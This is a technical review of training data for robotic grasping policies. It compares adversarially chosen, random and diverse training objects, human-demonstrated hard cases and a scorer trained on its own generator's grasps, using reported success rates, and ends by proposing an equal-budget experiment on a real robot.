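The team split the 153 hard cases in two. One researcher, wearing a virtual-reality headset, picked up the objects from the first half by hand in 32 minutes. The program kept only the two points where the fingers touched each object and checked that the robot's gripper could lift it there despite small position errors. This produced 58 usable demonstrations. The team held back the other half. New training runs then began from the same starting policy and included the demonstrated cases in a tenth of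 the attempts.

| Policy | New objects, flat | New objects, tilted | Demonstrated hard cases | Hidden hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 58.6% | 62.7% | 37.3% | 33.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.1% | 80.2% | 24.0% | 23.2% |
| Reinforcement learning and demonstrations | 85.2% | 80.9% | 45.2% | 33.6% |

Success nearly doubled on the demonstrated cases and rose by about ten points on the hidden ones. Part of the gain on the hidden cases arises because the team chose cases that the policies in the second row had failed, which put those policies at a disadvantage. A fresh run that wasn't used to choose the cases scored 21.2% on the demonstrated cases and 26.1% on the hidden ones. Compared with that run, the gain on the hidden cases is 7.5 points. Nearly all the hidden cases also involved either an object from the demonstrations in a different pose or a closely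 similar object.

On new kinds of objects, the demonstrations made no measurable difference. The estimated gain was 1.2 points for objects lying flat (95% interval −2.2 to 5.5) and 0.2 points for tilted ones. Targeted retraining lowered nominal success by at most a few points and raised it by at most about six, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had already raised it by 18 to 25 points. As the problem of weak labels would suggest, rewarding the robot for actually lifting the object helped far more with new objects than extra practice on its worst cases did.

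It also isn't clear how much the person contributed. The retrained policies got both the demonstrations and extra practice on the hard cases, and no run used the practice alone. A random search with 32 attempts per case found workable grasps for 54 of the 82 cases in the demonstration half, almost as many as the person's 58, so a program might have supplied similar training data.

In another simulated test, a complete arm sorted objects into bins. With six household objects that were new to the policies, it sorted 50 of 60 after training with demonstrations and 47 of 60 without. With objects from the hidden hard cases, it sorted 28 after training with demonstrations and 32 without. Neither difference is statistically significant, so this test did not reproduce the earlier gain on hard cases.

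Unni Krishnan and colleagues also found that Contact-GraspNet's results are unstable. When they ran it again from a different random camera viewpoint, success on new objects rose from 55.1% to 64.0% with the objects lying flat and fell from 50.3% to 39.5% with them tilted. CrashGen's reported gains are for the same network, so a ten-point difference would be weak evidence of improvement unless the evaluation averaged over several viewpoints.

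## Adversarial selection compared with plain variety

An adversary usually gives the robot more objects, a wider range of shapes, and shapes it currently fails to grasp. Only the last of these requires an adversary. In the attack experiments by Goel and colleagues, random deformations did most of the damage that optimized ones did, so training on random shapes might bring much of the same benefit with less computation.

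### An equal-budget comparison

A team could separate these effects by using one shape generator to build three training sets of, say, 250 objects each. The random set would contain whatever the generator produces. The diverse set would contain shapes that differ as much as possible from each other, which was the aim of the EGAD search by Morrison and colleagues. The adversarial set would contain the shapes on which the current policy fails most often.

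The team would then train the same network on each set, with the same number of grasp attempts, range of object sizes and criterion for a successful grasp. It would repeat the training from several random starting points and test every policy on the same ordinary objects, not chosen for difficulty. If policies trained on the diverse set grasped better than those trained on the random set, variety would be helping. If policies trained on the adversarial set did better than both, choosing objects that cause failures would be adding a benefit beyond variety.

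The sets differ only in the rule for selecting objects. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), which concerns agents in simulated worlds, describes a teacher that picks training tasks to maximize a utility. If the utility is the same for every task, the teacher picks at random, which is domain randomization. An adversary's utility is the policy's failure rate. Another option is to favour tasks that the policy solves some of the time. A simple score with this property is p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate:

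| Object | Random choice | Adversary, 1 − p | Partly learned, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never lifted (p = 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lifted half the time (p = 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Nearly always lifted (p = 0.95) | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A fair comparison should also count the computation used to find the adversarial objects. GRT tests about 100 shapes with 6,400 simulated grasps to find one CrashShape, so finding 250 would take about 25,000 shapes and 1.6 million grasps. With the same amount of computation, a random set could include far more than 250 objects. But if a team has to print every training object, printing is the main cost, and it is fairer to compare equal numbers of objects.

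Adversarial selection helps most when a type of object is common in ordinary use but rare in the generator's output. Suppose a policy always fails on objects with a thin rim. If one generated shape in 20 has such a rim, a random set of 250 contains about 12 examples, and the robot may learn from those. If only one in 1,000 has it, the random set has a 78% chance of containing none, and an adversary could supply the missing examples. But if only one kitchen object in 1,000 has a thin rim, learning to grasp them raises ordinary success by at most 0.1 percentage points.

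### Objects assembled at random

Variety can work even when the training objects look nothing like real ones. In *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping*, Tobin, Biewald and colleagues (2017) took more than 40,000 computer models of everyday objects from the ShapeNet collection and split them into over 400,000 convex parts. To make a training object, their program picked between 1 and 15 parts, scaled each at random and joined them so that each new part overlapped an earlier one. It then rescaled the result to a realistic size.

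The team trained the same network on a million scenes with random objects, a million with ShapeNet objects, or half a million of each. Each scene contained one object, and the simulator tried 2,000 grasps on it. The table gives success rates in simulation, averaged over three training runs.

| Training objects | New ShapeNet objects | New random objects | YCB household objects |
|---|---|---|---|
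| ShapeNet | 91% | 71% | 93% |
| Random | 89% | 84% | 92% |
| Half of each | 90% | 81% | 92% |

Training on random objects raised success on other random objects by 13 points but made almost no difference on household ones. The random set was also more varied, because the million ShapeNet scenes reused the same models in different sizes and orientations. More distinct shapes therefore did not produce a better policy for ordinary objects, although random shapes were an adequate substitute for realistic ones.

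The unrealistic objects were an adequate substitute for realistic ones only in large numbers. With smaller training sets, realistic objects led to significantly better results. This supports the concern Jiang's team raised about EGAD, that a network learns less from an unrealistic shape than from a realistic one. A small set of adversarial shapes could have the same weakness.

On a real robot, a simplified version of the network trained on random objects lifted 24 of 30 household objects, or 80% (95% interval 63% to 90%). Tobin and colleagues did not test the ShapeNet-trained network on the robot, so the two kinds of training object were compared only in simulation. One of the failures was a hammer, probably because the training objects varied in shape but each had uniform density, which left the network unprepared for the hammer's balance.

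### Toys made from four shapes

In *Learning to Grasp Anything by Playing with Random Toys*, Niu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used far fewer objects and tested the result much more thoroughly on a real robot. They built 250 toys from spheres, cuboids, cylinders and rings. Single shapes made up 103 of the toys, and the rest combined two to five pieces of random size and orientation. People steered the robot by remote control to pick up the toys, and the policy learned to imitate these demonstrations.

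After 1,500 demonstrations on a physical Franka arm, the policy succeeded in 67% of attempts on 64 YCB objects, with 16 attempts on each. It had not trained on any real household objects, although its vision network had been pre-trained on other images.

The most useful comparison involves π0-FAST, a much larger robot model pre-trained on many other demonstrations. It succeeded in 62% of attempts as released and 77% after further training on the toys. This gain of almost 15 points is unlikely to be luck, because with 64 test objects, the standard error of the average gain would be under 4 points even if the changes on individual objects had a standard deviation of 30 points.

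However, the extra training also adapted π0-FAST to the laboratory's robot, cameras and lighting, as Niu and colleagues acknowledge, so the gain may not come from the toys' shapes. A control model trained on 1,500 demonstrations with ordinary objects in the same laboratory would show how much the toys contributed.

The team selected these toys in the opposite way to an adversary, printing the 250 with the highest success rates in simulation. A robot can evidently learn to grasp many household objects from fairly easy shapes, but the team did not compare these toys with hard or randomly chosen ones.

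In simulation, Niu and colleagues varied the number of toys from 1 to 1,000 and the number of demonstrations up to 2,500. More toys helped, but with diminishing returns, and the set of 250 gave the best results. With enough demonstrations, even 15 toys gave good performance on household objects. The number of demonstrations mattered more. With 250 toys, success rose from 57% after 250 demonstrations to 80% after 2,500.

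Success also depended on how many pieces the toys had. After 250 demonstrations, success on household objects was 44% with only two-piece toys, 23% with toys of three or four pieces, and 10% with only five-piece toys. The full mixture reached 57%. Niu and colleagues point out that few of the household objects have five distinct parts. The most complex shapes were therefore the least useful for training, and an adversary that increasingly generated such shapes could make ordinary grasping worse.

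With 1,000 demonstrations, removing all toys with spheres lowered success from 71% to 63%, while removing toys with cuboids, cylinders or rings made almost no difference.

The choice of network had a larger effect than most of these changes. The team's network pools visual information only from the parts of the image that show the target object. When they replaced this with a more standard method and kept the same toys, the success rate after 2,500 demonstrations fell from 80% to 52%. The success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, another large pre-trained model, rose to 36% after 500 toy demonstrations and then fell to 13% after 2,500, apparently because the model overfitted to the toys. Comparing training sets can therefore be misleading if the network also changes.

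### Industrial parts

The GraspFactory dataset takes its variety from real designs instead of random assembly. Srinivas and colleagues sampled grasps on computer models of mechanical parts such as brackets, bearings and screws, and tested each grasp in a simulator. They trained one copy of an existing network on 12,903 of these parts and another on ACRONYM, an older grasp dataset made mostly from models of household objects. The table shows the share of successful grasps in simulation, with 100 grasps on each held-out object.

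| Training data | 353 GraspFactory objects | 95 ACRONYM objects |
|---|---|---|
| GraspFactory | 75% | 59% |
| ACRONYM | 8% | 57% |

The network trained on industrial parts did as well on ACRONYM's objects as the one trained on ACRONYM, but training on ACRONYM hardly helped with industrial parts. This is the clearest result in favour of a wider range of shapes, but the two training sets also differed in the number of objects and in how their makers simulated and labelled the grasps.

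Some of the results also look unstable. In a separate test on 13 parts, the ACRONYM-trained network scored zero on eight of them in each of two rounds. When only the random seed changed, its successes in 100 grasps rose from 0 to 47 on a part called the base and fell from 48 to 0 on a bolt. Many of its grasps put the fingers inside the object, so a systematic placement error may explain part of the gap.

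On a real robot, the GraspFactory-trained network succeeded in 693 of 720 grasps on eight parts, or 96%. This rate can't be compared with rates for unfamiliar household objects, because the system used a known computer model of each part to locate it and discarded grasps that would hit the table. Srinivas and colleagues did not run the ACRONYM-trained network on the robot because its grasps already looked poor, so the physical test did not measure the effect of the extra variety.

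Murali and colleagues made a similar comparison and found no benefit from drawing training objects from a more diverse collection. They trained one version of their GraspGen system on ACRONYM and another on roughly the same number of objects from Objaverse, which is larger and more diverse. The ACRONYM-trained version did slightly better on both test sets, including the one drawn from Objaverse. The two datasets came from different simulators, which may have hidden a small benefit from variety.

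### When more objects stop helping

Several studies of simulated multi-fingered hands suggest that adding more training objects can soon stop helping. In *GraspXL* (2024), a policy trained on 58 objects succeeded in 95.0% of grasps and one trained on 500 succeeded in 94.9%. *DemoGrasp* (2025) reports only a marginal gain from training on more than 175 objects. In *DexGraspNet 2.0* (2024), a model trained on 60 objects could grasp from piles containing 1,231 new ones, and it kept improving as the developers arranged the same 60 objects into more scenes.

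The hand policy by Xu and colleagues, which learns to recover from failed grasps, trained on 418 objects and worked on most of more than 20,000 new ones. The hand positions from which its training attempts began mattered more. The full version, which also receives simulated touch readings, succeeded on 92% of attempts with new objects. The rate was 54% when training used lower-quality starting grasps and 10% when it used none, although the training objects were the same. Like the hand policies of Chen's team, this policy did worse on household objects than on EGAD's shapes. The version for real robots succeeded on 95% of attempts with EGAD objects and 70% with YCB objects.

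These results do not rule out a benefit from adversarial objects. A policy that already succeeds 95% of the time has little room to improve on average, and 442 more ordinary objects may contain few examples of whatever causes the remaining failures. But the results suggest comparing an adversary with other uses of the same effort, such as more scenes, starting positions or demonstrations per object.

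### Training on the system's own mistakes

GraspGen's scorer, the network that ranks proposed grasps, shows how a system can learn from its failures without an opponent. The generator that proposes the grasps trains only on successful ones, and some of its poses put a finger slightly inside the object or leave the gripper too far from it. The scorer has to filter out these poses before the robot moves.

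Standard training data lack such errors. For instance, ACRONYM's failed grasps never overlap the object. In on-generator training, the scorer instead learns from simulated tests of grasps proposed by the finished generator, with 2,000 grasps for each of about 7,000 training objects.

An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose the generator proposes 100 grasps, of which 70 would succeed and 30 have a finger slightly inside the object. If the scorer cannot recognize the overlap, the grasp it ranks highest may succeed only about 70% of the time. If it learns to reject 25 of the 30 bad grasps and keeps all the good ones, 70 of the remaining 75, or 93%, would succeed.

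The 6.5% deficit that Murali and colleagues found with standard data is in the area under a curve that plots the success rate of the selected grasps against the share of known good grasps they cover, so it does not mean that the robot would drop 6.5% more objects.

In on-generator training, unlike adversarial training, the generator is not rewarded for fooling the scorer and does not change in response to it. Its proposals include easy successes as well as failures, in the same proportions as in actual use. An adversary would shift that mixture towards the worst cases, which could teach the scorer more about rare errors but less about common ones. The experiment shows the value of matching the training data to the system's own behaviour, but only in simulation, because the physical tests compared GraspGen with other complete systems and did not include the scorer trained on standard data.

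### Failures that are too hard to learn from

An adversary can also choose objects that are too difficult for the robot to learn from. In *Uni-PNP* (2026), a robot learns to bring objects into a requested pose by grasping and pushing them. When training began with the full set of objects that the gripper could not simply grasp, success stayed near zero for all 15,000 rounds. The robot rarely found the right sequence of contacts by chance, so it had few successes to learn from. It did learn when training started with simpler objects, on which it could practise grasping, and added the difficult ones later.

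The failure-mining experiment by Unni Krishnan and colleagues had a milder form of the same problem. A person attempted the 82 hard cases that the team had set aside for demonstration, and 23 seemed physically impossible. The search had also found 327 cases that the finished policies solved in two to five of six tries. The p(1 − p) score would favour these partly learned cases, but the team left them out of the demonstrations, so the experiment cannot show which group would have been better for training.

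On hard cases that the person never demonstrated, the retraining only brought success back to about its level before reinforcement learning. Ordinary training had raised average success but made the policy worse at some grasps, and the targeted practice did more to restore those grasps than to add new ability.

### What the designs can separate

Results from Tobin's, Niu's and Srinivas's teams support training on a wide range of objects. The GraspGen scorer and the gains on mined hard cases support training on a system's own failures. Vinitsky's locomotion experiments, which did compare adversaries with domain randomization, had mixed results. The designs of these studies can be compared, but their success rates cannot, because the robots, objects and tests differ.

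| Study | Main difference in training | What else differed | Compared on a real robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobin and colleagues | Random or realistic objects | Number of distinct shapes | No |
| Niu and colleagues, π0-FAST | With or without toys | Practice with the laboratory's robot and cameras | Yes |
| Srinivas and colleagues | Industrial or household objects | Number of objects, simulation and labelling | No |
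| Murali and colleagues, scorer | The generator's own grasps or standard ones | Little else | No |
| Unni Krishnan and colleagues | With or without demonstrated hard cases | Extra practice on those cases | No |
| Pinto and colleagues | With or without shaking and snatching | Amount of data, grip force and possibly the choice of grasps | Yes |

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared equal numbers of random, diverse and adversarial training objects on a real robot. The CrashGen thesis comes closest, but its abstract mentions no set of random or diverse shapes. The Baxter experiment by Pinto and colleagues compared policies on a real robot, but its adversary disturbed the grasp and did not choose objects.

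Such an experiment would be feasible. Niu and colleagues' physical test uses 64 objects with 16 attempts on each, or 1,024 attempts per policy. If each attempt took 50 seconds, as in Pinto and Gupta's 2015 project, testing one policy from each of the three sets would take about 43 hours. If the differences between policies varied from object to object as much as they did in the full-force Baxter test, 64 objects would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 10 percentage points. Detecting a smaller advantage for adversarial objects would require more test objects, and repeating the training from several starting points would multiply the robot time.
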